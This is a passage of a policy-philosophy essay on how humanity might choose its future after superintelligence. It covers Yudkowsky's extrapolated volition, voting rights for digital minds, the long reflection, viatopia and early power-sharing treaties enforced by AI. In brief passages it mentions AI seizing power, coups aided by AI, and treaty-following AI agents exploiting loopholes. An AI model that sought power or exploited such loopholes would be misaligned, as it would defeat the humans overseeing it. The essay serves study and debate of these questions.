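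A designer could treat the future the same way, by fixing how humanity will choose it and leaving the choice open. Bostrom called this approach *indirect normativity* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so we should defer to it where we can. One version would tell the AI to do whatever is morally right. Yudkowsky objects that a programmer has to give the AI a question it can compute, and the word "right" alone doesn't specify one.

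In 2001 Yudkowsky left the decision about a Sysop to a benevolent AI. Three years later he tried to say how such an AI should decide.

### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who can have one of two boxes. Fred wants the diamond that is in one of them. He guesses that it is in box A and decides to take that box, but the diamond is in box B. His *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A friend who knew where it was and silently handed him box A wouldn't be helping him.

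The AI would work out the volition of everyone alive. It would model each person's mind and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and better, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve. He says Steve hurts people, but the AI can see that he just hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred would be horrified by the murder once he became that person, Yudkowsky wouldn't count it as part of Fred's volition.

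Yudkowsky names three of the ways the estimate can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability, such as a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, such as refusing a banana if you had one and complaining if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. Fred would accept the point about the boxes at once, but he might find the wishes of a vastly more intelligent Fred incomprehensible.

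The AI should be quicker to act on a warning from our remote future selves than on a request, because nobody can check what they would want. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that they would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. He thinks this would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake. Broad prohibitions would need more agreement than narrow ones. Otherwise a future self with an incomprehensible objection to medicine could do a great deal of harm by prohibiting it.

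### Where wishes agree

The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree. Yudkowsky says that a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent. If each side's weight were its numbers multiplied by the strength of its preference, each member of the minority would have to care more than six times as much as each member of the majority for the minority to win.

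He expects more agreement than we see today, partly because many quarrels rest on factual mistakes. He also thinks hatreds cancel out while goodwill adds up. If a hundred people are split into two hostile halves, any plan to harm one half has fifty people for it and fifty against. If five people on each side come to wish everybody well, every such plan fails by 55 to 45. But this only works when the groups are of similar size. If they number eighty and twenty, and a tenth of each come to wish everybody well, a plan to harm the smaller group still passes by 72 to 28.

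*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that an AI must help it discover. This is a fair objection to the more hopeful accounts, but Yudkowsky's proposal can survive a good deal of disagreement. He writes on Arbital that nearly everyone would want not to become paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but it should stay out of matters like pizza toppings, on which people may never agree. If the AI found no agreement about anything, he says, that would suggest that the programmers had defined volition badly, and it should shut down safely.

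Staying out of a dispute is harder for an AI when somebody has to settle it. If people would never agree about whether a company may delete a conscious program, an AI that leaves the question alone in practice lets the company decide.

### What the AI would do with the answer

Yudkowsky intended this process, which he called an *initial dynamic*, to work out what should replace it rather than to govern forever. Humanity's extrapolated volition might call for another superintelligence, a legislature or a constitution, or for the AI to switch itself off. He guessed that people would want a few background rules that worked like laws of nature and were simple enough for anyone to learn. One present rule of this kind is that everybody grows old and dies. But he kept his guesses out of the starting code because rules are easier to add than to remove.

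He refused to include a bill of rights for the same reason. If he wrote down ten rights, he expected to get at least three wrong. He also turned against some of his own rules for measuring agreement two days after writing them, because they required people to compromise. If people have to compromise on whether to keep that requirement, they will probably never get rid of it.

The programmers could look at the predicted outcome before letting the AI act on it, or appoint a *Last Judge* who looks and answers only yes or no. Yudkowsky worried that a judge might veto a future because of changes that made it better. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended but disgusted by marriages between black and white people. He also worried that programmers who disliked the results might be tempted to keep adjusting the process until they got one they wanted, so he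 would allow them about three attempts and thought sixteen would be far too many.

By the time of the Arbital account, Yudkowsky thought extrapolated volition was much too difficult to attempt with anyone's first superintelligence. He thought the first should do some limited task that removes the immediate danger, and people could agree beforehand to try extrapolated volition with the second. This makes the plan more realistic, but whoever controls the first AI must still keep the agreement once they have the power to break it.

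### Who gets a vote

The main objection is that a procedure is a design too. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone who wants an AI to follow society's values must settle three things: whose values count (*standing*), how the AI finds out what those values are (*measurement*), and how it combines them (*aggregation*). The programmers can't leave these questions to the AI, because its answers depend on how they set it up. Similarly, American women first got the vote because men, who already had it, voted to give it to them. Yudkowsky accepted the general point, writing that the "decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

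The outcome can depend on whether the procedure counts digital minds. Suppose that eight billion humans and ten billion conscious digital minds exist when the process begins, and that a majority decides whether companies may create such minds and delete them at will. After extrapolation, 70 per cent of the humans would still say yes, because they benefit, and 95 per cent of the digital minds would say no. Companies would be allowed to do this if only humans were counted, but not if the digital minds were counted too.

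If only humans vote, the companies win with 70 per cent. If digital minds vote too, the companies get 6.1 billion of 18 billion votes, about 34 per cent, and lose. An earlier vote on who may vote doesn't help. The humans who want to keep deleting digital minds would vote to exclude them, while a mixed electorate would vote to keep them in, so neither result would show whether the electorate was the right one.

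Yudkowsky would begin with the humans now alive and let their extrapolated volitions admit others, such as chimpanzees. If digital minds matter morally, people who knew more and were kinder might recognise this, and the 70 per cent would shrink. He also argued that the judgment has to come from human beings somehow. A programmer who gives digital minds the vote from the start is also relying on a human conscience, their own.

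Caution is also a reason to leave digital minds out at first. Humans can admit them later if excluding them was a mistake, but if they wrongly admit ten billion, those minds can block any attempt to reverse the decision. On Arbital, Yudkowsky similarly argues that animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and that animals might outvote us and choose a world in which they rule over other, suffering animals. Some philosophers would still include all sentient beings from the start, because they think leaving any out risks suffering on an astronomical scale.

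But Yudkowsky has other reasons for his choice of voters. He leaves out the dead partly because they can't object, and he includes young children and isolated tribes partly because they will live in the future the AI shapes. A digital mind that already exists could object, and it would live in that future too. By those standards, it has a better claim to a vote than a chimpanzee or Leo Szilard, the dead physicist he uses as an example.

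Giving digital minds votes raises the same problem that copying caused for dividing up the solar system. A million minds that doubled every day would outnumber eight billion humans after thirteen days, and whoever trained them might choose how they vote. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could bias an AI that follows society's aggregate values by changing who makes up society, such as through fertility policy. Copying digital minds would be much faster than changing birth rates. Limiting the vote to minds created before a cut-off date would stop this, but people who knew the date would rush to create voters before then.

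The designer could instead give digital minds a fixed share of the vote, however many there are. With the figures above, the companies win only if that share is below about 31 per cent. So whoever sets the share decides the question, even if they have never thought about deletion.

### How the votes combine

A seemingly harmless rule for combining wishes can also go badly wrong. Bostrom once suggested handling moral uncertainty with an imaginary parliament, where delegates for each moral theory bargain and use their limited influence on what they care about most. On Arbital, Yudkowsky liked this idea for extrapolated volition because a small group who cared strongly about animals could protect them from a majority who didn't care much either way.

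The outcome of bargaining depends on what happens if the talks fail. In Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen delegate then gets complete control. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this could be a fatal flaw. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everybody else, and that this hell would be a hundred times as bad as the best future would be good. If the talks fail, everybody else has a 99 per cent chance of gaining one unit of value and a 1 per cent chance of losing a hundred, which averages slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to give up the whole future in return for a promise not to be tortured. Yudkowsky agreed in 2023, and added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't clever enough to carry out his proposal.

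Flaws like this are easy to miss if nobody has written the rule down. Baum and Slavkovik (Kevin Baum, not Seth) find in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that people who try to align AI with human values often combine those values only implicitly.

Yudkowsky also worried that 80 per cent of humanity might be selfish even after extrapolation. They might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since the voters themselves would lose nothing by it. In 2004 he thought that adjusting the process to prevent this would defeat its purpose. He later proposed in Arbital that the people who contributed to the project be extrapolated separately and given a veto. If they use it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if those people had unchecked power.

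This seems wise, but it gives the project's contributors a power that nobody else has. It also requires a judgment about what a good outcome looks like, which the procedure was supposed to avoid. A reader commenting on the same page points out that even equal votes are controversial. A rich person might want votes to reflect present influence, and a traditionalist might want to include everyone who has ever lived. The commenter adds that equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. If the aim is to stop people from fighting over AI, equal votes seem unlikely to win over those best placed to fight.

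### Does a procedure need less knowledge?

A defender of procedures can admit that they are commitments and still argue that they are easier to get right. Yudkowsky expected to get three of his ten rights wrong, which suggests a 70 per cent chance that each one is correct. If the chances are independent, the whole list has less than a 3 per cent chance of being correct. Someone who makes only Baum's three choices, with the same reliability, has a 34 per cent chance of getting them all right. That is about twelve times better but still not good enough for something permanent.

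Yudkowsky hoped that the programmers wouldn't need to get everything right, because a good enough process would repair its own mistakes. If it repairs each mistake with 80 per cent probability, each choice's chance of ending up correct rises from 70 to 94 per cent, and the chance that all three are correct is 83 per cent. This is the best argument for committing to a procedure, but it requires the process to detect its own mistakes. A purely human electorate that likes deleting digital minds won't recognise that it has left anybody out. If the process can't repair a mistake about standing, the chance that all three choices are correct falls to 62 per cent, and even perfect repair of the other two couldn't raise it above 70. Yudkowsky thought that different starting points might lead to different, equally self-consistent results, and he didn't mind as long as the result was a nice place to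 live.

A procedure such as having an AI extrapolate human wishes requires much less knowledge of the future than a design does, but much more knowledge of how to make an AI do something that complicated. The AI's work would also be hard to check. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of proposals, asks how we would know whether an AI's account of our considered wishes was accurate or subtly wrong.

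One response is to fix a few things regardless of what people would want. *Position* (2026) proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs them. If extrapolated humanity approved of kindly deception, an AI that followed Yudkowsky's procedure would deceive people, while one with this floor would not. We can also check an AI's accuracy today. But honesty is a substantive value, so anyone who adds it is partly designing the outcome again. This may be an improvement, since people have better grounds for confidence in honesty than in any particular way of extrapolating eight billion minds.

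### The long reflection

People could also do the thinking themselves. Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted the *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, works out what the best society would be before making irreversible choices. AI advisers could help, but people wouldn't have to accept an answer whose reasoning they hadn't followed. This matters if a value is yours partly because you arrived at it yourself.

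The plan works only if reflection makes progress, but well-informed people may keep disagreeing. Suppose three equal groups are choosing between settling the galaxy, leaving it wild, and filling it with happy digital minds. The first group ranks the options in that order. The second prefers wilderness, then digital minds, then settlement. The third prefers digital minds, then settlement, then wilderness. Two of the three groups prefer settlement to wilderness, two prefer wilderness to digital minds, and two prefer digital minds to settlement.

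None of these people is confused, and more facts needn't change their rankings. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the option that enters last will win, so the chair who sets the order of voting decides what happens to the galaxy. The Marquis de Condorcet found this problem in the eighteenth century, and thousands of years of thought wouldn't remove it unless somebody changed their mind.

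Agreement might not prove much either. People who spend centuries under the same institutions and consult the same AI advisers may agree because those institutions or advisers shaped their views. The attempt to preserve many possible futures could then fail even if no one forbids any of them.

Somebody also has to decide when to end a pause for reflection. Suppose people have a 50 per cent chance of choosing well today, and each century of reflection halves the chance of a mistake. Each century also carries a 5 per cent risk that the arrangement collapses or somebody captures it, and then everything is lost. Stopping after three centuries gives the best chance of a good result, about 80 per cent. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the best choice is to stop after one, with a 60 per cent chance. The right length depends on how safe the pause is and how quickly people learn, and they would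 have to estimate both during the pause. The survey suggests that deciding when reflection is finished may take "godlike oversight" or institutions that nobody knows how to build.

### Keeping order in the meantime

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has described how he thinks a small group should behave if it ends up with this kind of power. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of advanced AI. Since none exists, he thinks whoever is in position may have to act to prevent a catastrophe. But he thinks it would be wrong for them to decide how the future goes, so they should protect it while deliberately avoiding shaping it themselves.

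Soares suggests imagining that the Romans had permanently fixed their moral views two thousand years ago. Our own views may look as bad to our descendants as the Romans' do to us. He would therefore end the immediate danger first, which would also relieve the time pressure, and only then pass the larger questions to some process that lets people's values mature. If a group did this well, it wouldn't matter which group it was. Soares rejects the idea that doing nothing would be more modest, because he expects that AI would then destroy the world and people would not be free to choose their future.

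This is a good answer to the claim that anyone who acts must be imposing their own values, since a firefighter who saves a library doesn't choose what its readers will think. But a group that could stop everybody else from building dangerous AI would have enormous power, and it would have to choose who takes over from it. Soares is fairly optimistic that it would choose well, because he thinks people capable of making such an AI safe would probably see this danger too. But skill at a very hard technical problem seems to be weak evidence of willingness to give up power. He also thinks failure to make the AI safe is by far the most likely outcome, so his optimism applies only if the group succeeds.

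Leaving later generations free to choose anything also leaves them free to choose torture. Someone who cares above all about ending suffering may find it very hard to turn down a permanent ban on torture, even if it would make their other opinions permanent too.

The long reflection faces a similar problem on a larger scale. It needs a world safe from catastrophe, but according to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, making the world that safe will very probably require irreversible decisions about world government, space, AI and human enhancement. Those are the decisions the reflection was supposed to consider. Voluntary restraint probably wouldn't be enough. If 200 governments each had a 99 per cent chance of keeping the peace for a century, the chance that all of them did would be only 13 per cent.

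Somebody would therefore have to enforce the pause. This could be a treaty organisation or an interim AI guardian of the kind the AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed. It needn't be a singleton if it only polices dangers such as biological weapons and unsafe AI. However, a guardian that had to keep every important choice open would also have to prevent anyone from claiming the galaxy, creating an electorate of digital minds or permanently altering the next generation's values. Each of these tasks would bring it closer to being a singleton, and the people who run it would have their own views about when the reflection should end.

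The guardian can't be neutral either. If it bans the creation of digital minds until the reflection is over, only humans will decide their fate, and the companies in the earlier example will win. The companies will lose if it instead allows digital minds to be created and gives them votes. The conclusion reached after a few centuries of careful thought could then depend mostly on a temporary rule about which minds could be created.

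### Aiming for a place on the way

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of *viatopia*, which he defines in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as an intermediate stage when society is on track for something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career they want can still see that a good education will help.

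MacAskill contrasts this with two other attitudes. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, and later generations usually find their ideals appalling. Protopianism, a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this is sensible but not enough when many huge problems arrive together. It offers no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to become wiser first.

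To describe viatopia, MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of *primary goods*, which rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that a society might have primary goods too, and his provisional list includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and to trade, and very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging debates so that better arguments win.

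This requires much less of a designer than extrapolated volition does. People could reduce the risk of war next year without deciding who votes on the fate of the galaxy, and they could drop a measure that turned out badly. But the argument for societal primary goods resembles the convergent-goals argument that almost any superintelligence would want resources and better technology. Goods that help a society reach almost any aim will also help it reach a terrible one. A rich, peaceful and technically brilliant society that saw nothing wrong with deleting conscious programs would delete more of them. Whether the goods lead to a good future therefore depends almost entirely on the second list, the conditions for steering well, which are much harder to specify.

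Some of them also conflict. MacAskill wants to keep options open, but he also wants viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. A constitution that is hard to overturn already closes some options, including adopting a different constitution. Somebody also has to judge which arguments are better before anyone can arrange for the better ones to win.

The phrase "on track" is important too. An earlier definition, quoted in *outdated version why viatopia is important*, requires only that society *can* guide itself towards near-best outcomes. Many societies might have that ability and never use it. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, reports that MacAskill thinks the best future is probably a very narrow target. If so, a society needs more than a wide choice of futures, because most of those futures will miss the target. To know that a society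 was on track, people would need some confidence in how it makes decisions, which brings back the questions about voters and voting rules.

MacAskill gives his most concrete example in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. Once safe human-level AI exists, the leading country would invite representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution for the world that follows. They would decide how to divide outer space and what rights AIs should have. If a month is too short, they could adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate. The process might take months if the delegates trusted AI advice, or thousands of years if they insisted on doing all the thinking themselves.

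Even this modest plan needs a voting rule before the first meeting. If each country has one vote, a citizen of Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, counts for roughly 140,000 times as much as a citizen of India. If votes follow population, a handful of large countries can outvote all the others. AIs have no country to represent them, so they would have no say in the first draft of their own rights unless the hosts invited them. With a one-year constitution, the delegates could correct that exclusion at the next meeting, but only if the excluded AIs still existed.

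## Reasons to commit before the singularity

MacAskill's plan for a constitutional convention relies on the leading country to invite everyone else after it has human-level AI. By then it may know it is going to win, and it would be offering a share of power to countries that could no longer stop it from keeping all of it. People who favour committing early think the leading country should be asked to agree now, while it still has something to gain from agreeing.

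### Deals that depend on ignorance

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some agreements about the world after an intelligence explosion benefit everyone who signs, but only if they are signed before anyone knows how things will turn out. Similarly, you can insure a house against lightning only before lightning strikes it.

Suppose two countries each have an even chance of ending up with all the resources. Each values a share at its square root, so the whole is worth 1 and half is worth about 0.71. Without an agreement, each has an expected value of 0.5. Agreeing to split everything equally guarantees each about 0.71, so both should sign. Once one of them has won, signing would leave it with 0.71 instead of 1, so it no longer has a reason to.

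The formula for the value of waiting, by which learning more before a choice can never make you worse off, applies to one person choosing alone. Learning more can do harm here because two countries are choosing. Once one of them learns that it no longer needs the other, they lose the chance to make the deal that would have protected both.

The gain comes entirely from the square root. If both countries value resources in simple proportion, half of everything is worth 0.5, the same as the coin toss, and the deal gains them nothing. The square root is probably the better description of a government that mainly wants its citizens to live well, because a tiny part of the solar system would make them all rich. Simple proportion better describes a government that wants statues of its founder on as many planets as possible, since twice as many planets hold twice as many statues. The deal therefore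 appeals least to fanatics, whom one would most like to bind. It can still work if only one side dislikes risk. If the statue-builders get 60 per cent and the others 40, the deal is worth 0.6 to the statue-builders and 0.63 to the others, so both do better than the 0.5 they would expect from the coin toss.

In its main example, about the United States and China, Forethought assumes a much stronger dislike of risk than the square root implies. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser keeps 1. Each side values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Each side would therefore value an even chance of winning the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give it 5,000.

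One way to measure the gain is to give each side the smallest share it would accept rather than take its chances, and see how much is left over.

| Leader's chance of winning | Left over if value is proportional | If value is the square root | If value is the order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 0% | 18% | 60% |
| 99% | 0% | 2% | 9% |

Nobody has measured how much less a government would value its second galaxy than its first, so we don't know which column is correct. The calculation also assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each country thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and has square-root values, each will demand at least 64 per cent of everything, and no split can satisfy both. With the order-of-magnitude values they could still agree, since each would settle for about 16 per cent.

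Delay usually reduces what the two sides can gain from a deal. If the odds today are 80 to 20, the square-root countries can gain 32 per cent of everything by making a deal. Suppose that by next year the leader's chance is equally likely to have risen to 95 per cent or fallen to 65. The gain would then be 9.5 per cent or 45.5 per cent, an average of 27.5. So even the country that is behind, and might hope for better odds, should expect waiting to shrink the gain. Forethought proves that, under its assumptions, this holds from any starting odds, provided both sides revise their estimates rationally. The leader may have reason to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer it a larger share to sign now.

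Forethought also describes deals between individuals, some of which work even when value is proportional to resources. Ava thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain moral theory is correct, in which case she could do a hundred times as much good with her money. Ben values money the same either way. Each expects to have 50 units whatever happens. They agree that Ben will give Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is correct, and that she will give him 6 of hers if it isn't. Ben's expected total rises from 50 units to 50.4, and the good Ava expects to do nearly doubles. They might ask an AI they both trust to decide, years later, whether the theory was correct. This seems the weakest part of the proposal, because people who disagree about a moral theory may also disagree about which AI reasons well about it.

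Forethought thinks power-sharing between large states or companies is the most promising of these deals, though also the hardest to arrange. Such a deal settles how much each side gets but leaves open how each will govern its share. The signatories need to know very little about the world after a singularity, as long as they believe someone else might win everything.

A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the argument, doubted that everyone would need to sign in advance. Some kinds of agent might work out afterwards what they would have agreed to and then do it, like an insurer that pays people whose houses burned down although they never bought a policy. If the winner had a 50 per cent chance of acting this way, the square-root countries would already expect 0.60 without a deal, and signing one would gain them half as much as before. They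 would still have a good reason to sign. The commenter accepted such deals as long as they give way to the better arrangement if it appears.

### What can wait for superintelligence

Another reply is that people needn't settle any of this, because a superintelligence will either take over, making our agreements worthless, or do what we want and solve these problems better than we could. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this reasoning for problems like finding new drugs, where AI will soon work so much faster that earlier efforts by hand will hardly matter. The reasoning fails if a problem arrives before superintelligence can help with it, or if the opportunity to solve it closes first. An opportunity can close because early rules set precedents, because treaties and training take years that AI can't do much to shorten, or because people find out who is going to have power.

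MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a country could come to dominate all others without attacking anyone, by collecting solar energy in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches Earth, so a country that collected a thousandth of the Sun's light would have over a million times as much solar energy as falls on the whole planet. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which increased its territory about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and which is still powerful largely because of that land.

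Countries need to agree early on whether anyone may go to other stars first, because a country that already had superintelligence and a fleet of spacecraft would gain little from a rule against using them. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest an international agreement that nobody may send missions beyond the solar system without wide consent. If it held, the question of how to divide up the galaxy could wait for better advice. Even someone who distrusts all designs for the future might support this commitment, because it leaves that larger question open.

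The other reason to hurry is that early agreements set precedents. Writing in 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements about space by around 2027, and the last important one had stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. But an early precedent can also be a bad one, because the diplomats who draft the next agreement will probably be thinking about satellites and small mining companies. A rule that whoever digs up an asteroid owns it might work well for a company that brings home a few tonnes of platinum, but very badly for machines that build copies of themselves from whatever they dig up. In that case, it might be better to have no rule than an early one. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope to reduce this danger by explaining the prospects for AI to the experts in space law, a small enough group that this seems possible. The idea will sound absurd, but serious people have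 considered absurd-sounding ideas before. According to Forethought, people treated the first serious proposal to auction radio frequencies as a joke, and the first American auction later raised more than $600 million.

The other case is a group of people using AI to seize a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before the danger of AI seizing power for itself, because an AI helped by people who already held some power wouldn't need to be as capable. If the plotters succeeded, they would control any later superintelligence, and nobody else could use it to restore the old government. Prevention is also getting harder, because although almost every American might agree today that no small group should have complete control of the government, people who expect to be in that group will become less willing to agree.

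Constitutions forbid human beings to stage coups, but somebody still has to decide what an AI in the army should do. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine one instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President. If the President gives an order that may be unconstitutional, how confident must the AI be that the order is unlawful before it refuses? If 10 per cent is enough, it will refuse many lawful orders in an emergency. If it must be 99 per cent sure, a president with skilled lawyers could get it to do almost anything. A human officer would work out what to do, perhaps after talking to other officers, but a million copies of one AI would all do the same thing. The army has to set the threshold before it installs the AI, and that requires hardly any knowledge of the posthuman world.

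The test identifies problems people must work on early, but it doesn't show that they must settle them permanently. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* urges people to start writing principles for superintelligence now, because the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might leave no time to draft them. This is sensible advice, but following it doesn't commit anyone to adopting the draft.

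### Asking while you can still refuse

Most people have some influence over those who rule them because rulers need their work, their taxes and sometimes their willingness to fight. *Forging A New AGI Social Contract* describes this as an old and mostly unspoken bargain, in which people exchange their labour for income, security and a stake in the economy. AI that could do the work would remove people's side of the bargain. Workers can stop a factory today by going on strike, but they couldn't if robots ran it. So anyone who wants a permanent right to a share of the wealth should demand it while others still depend on their work.

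Machine-learning researchers are the clearest example of a group whose influence won't last, because most of it will disappear when AI can do their jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they form a "union of concerned computer scientists" whose members would refuse to work for any company or government that crossed certain lines. They would have to do it soon. Judging by Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI now does, their influence may have begun to shrink.

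Such a threat can also speed up what it is meant to prevent, since a company whose researchers may walk out has one more reason to automate their work. The people with leverage today also aren't necessarily those who will need protection. A researcher in San Francisco can make demands of an AI company, but a farmer in Malawi can't. The argument from uncertainty doesn't help the farmer either. In the example of the two countries, each side gets a share because it might have won. Someone with no chance of winning gives up nothing by signing, so the others have no selfish reason to include them.

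The same reasoning has a more dangerous version. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) studies bargains between two sides whose relative strength is about to change. The side that is stronger now would accept a promise of future payments, but it knows that the other side will want to break the promise once it becomes stronger. So it uses its power to secure what it can now, which may mean going to war.

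Suppose a country that is falling behind in AI could attack now and expect to get 35 per cent of everything, leaving the leader with 45 per cent and destroying the rest. If the leader offers it 40 per cent for ever, both will do better than they would by fighting. But in five years the leader will be strong enough to get away with giving it only 5 per cent. The weaker country foresees this, so it attacks. A believable promise would prevent the war, so enforcement matters even to people who have no interest in dividing up the galaxy.

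Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising side doesn't limit its own future strength, as states sometimes do by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. The leader in AI might similarly build its largest data centres where the other side could disable them. This would be a strange thing for a government to do, but there is a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear weapons so that the United States and the Soviet Union would remain vulnerable to each other.

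### Who would make the winner keep its word

A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken deals they made when they were weaker. Forethought accepts that a bad reputation and sanctions wouldn't deter a country that was about to dominate everyone, but it considers several other ways to hold such a country to its promise.

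The simplest deal is for both sides to grow in step, watch each other, and retaliate against small violations. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow worked roughly this way, with satellites and inspectors to check compliance. Such a deal works only if each side can see what the other is doing, both care enough about the future, and no single violation can be decisive. The last condition is difficult to meet because the deal is most valuable when one side could suddenly take everything, which is also when retaliation would come too late.

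AI might make promises easier to believe. *Treaty-Following AI*, by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, proposes that states use AI agents that loyally follow instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. A government whose army and factories ran on such agents couldn't easily cheat, because the agents would refuse to help. *Law-Following AI 3* gives the example of two companies considering whether to split the profits from advanced AI. A company acts only through its agents, so neither will want to sign unless the other can show that its agents will honour the agreement. If those agents are AI systems, the other side might be able to inspect them, whereas nobody can inspect a human agent's intentions.

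During an inspection, a rival's inspectors could learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI delegates could negotiate in private, report only the agreement and forget everything else. An AI inspector could perhaps report only on compliance and forget the rest in the same way. But it could only examine the systems it was shown, so a government could show it compliant agents and run others in a hidden data centre. Maas and Olasunkanmi also warn that agents could find loopholes in the treaty's text, and their proposal depends on engineers being able to make an AI follow a treaty reliably.

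Forethought also suggests that the two powers could jointly build a military force, controlled by AI systems, that would enforce the deal against either of them. A human force that strong would be an extremely valuable target for bribery or capture. An AI force might be harder to corrupt if both sides had helped to design it and could check its motives. However, a force that can defeat both of the strongest powers on Earth is much like a Sysop with few duties, so anyone who objects to a permanent AI guardian will object to this force too.

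One reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* thought that, instead of dividing resources, the two countries should build a single superintelligence together with the aim of doing good, which would also solve the problem of enforcement. Another replied that if the countries could cooperate that well, they should agree not to build one until people broadly agreed on how to do it safely. For a careful government, the second suggestion seems to me a better use of so much trust, because it would be easier to reverse a promise not to build a superintelligence than to remove one that ruled both countries.

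All these methods need AI that is capable enough to enforce a treaty and that both sides have tested enough to trust. If that takes three years and one side has a decisive lead after two, the methods will come too late. A doubtful deal may still be worth signing. If the worst outcome of signing is the original coin toss, any chance that the winner will keep its word is a gain. But a country that relies on the deal may slow down or lower its guard. If that cut its chance of winning to 20 per cent whenever the other side cheated, the square-root country would need to be about 59 per cent confident that the other side would comply for signing to be worthwhile.

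Individuals can go to court, but that may not help much either. In most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. If a government later gave every citizen a certificate for a share of the stars, those certificates might be worth far more than everything people own now. Deals backed by present savings would then be too small to matter, and larger ones would depend on private promises.

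### The people who don't sign

*Carving up the future* describes the treaty in which Spain and Portugal divided the non-Christian world between them. They finished negotiating it within fifteen months of Columbus's return from his first Atlantic voyage in March 1493, although they had no maps of what they were dividing and Columbus insisted until he died that he had reached Asia. The treaty still had lasting effects. Brazilians, for example, speak Portuguese today because of where the line fell.

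Forethought's basic case for early deals is that everyone who signs does better by their own standards and nobody else is hurt. The Treaty of Tordesillas largely achieved the first of these, sparing Spain and Portugal much conflict over lands that neither had explored, but the people who lived there had no say. An agreement between the United States and China to share the resources of space would likewise divide something neither owns, and about four in five people live in other countries.

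Forethought reasonably answers that the deal should be compared with what would happen without it. If one power would otherwise take everything, people elsewhere would have no share to lose. They may be better off with two powers than with one, because they could compare the two systems, trade with both, and perhaps move from one to the other. This is convincing if the alternative is a single winner. But if India, Europe and others would otherwise keep some independent power, a pact between the two strongest powers could make everyone else worse off.

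Forethought thinks that deals made in real uncertainty might also be fairer than deals made once everybody knows who is strong. Such deals might be a little like the choice the economist John Harsanyi analyzed in 1955. He showed that people who had no idea what position they would occupy in society, and who wanted the best result on average, would choose the arrangement with the greatest total welfare. But the uncertainty here is narrow, because neither the United States nor China has to consider ending up in the position of Tuvalu, or of a digital mind that nobody has created yet.

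People outside a negotiation can still influence it. *Carving up the future* gives the example of the first Geneva Convention, which began when a Swiss businessman came upon the aftermath of a terrible battle and wrote a book with concrete proposals. A committee of five took them up and organised an international conference. Negotiators in a hurry may borrow a good draft if one already exists, so it's worth writing one in advance. This gives outsiders some influence over the wording, but no power to refuse the result.

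### Agreeing to the wrong thing

Whoever wins will regret having promised to share, just as someone whose house never burned down might regret paying for insurance, but that kind of regret doesn't show that signing was a mistake. A more serious worry is that people will sign for bad reasons and realize it only when they can no longer get out.

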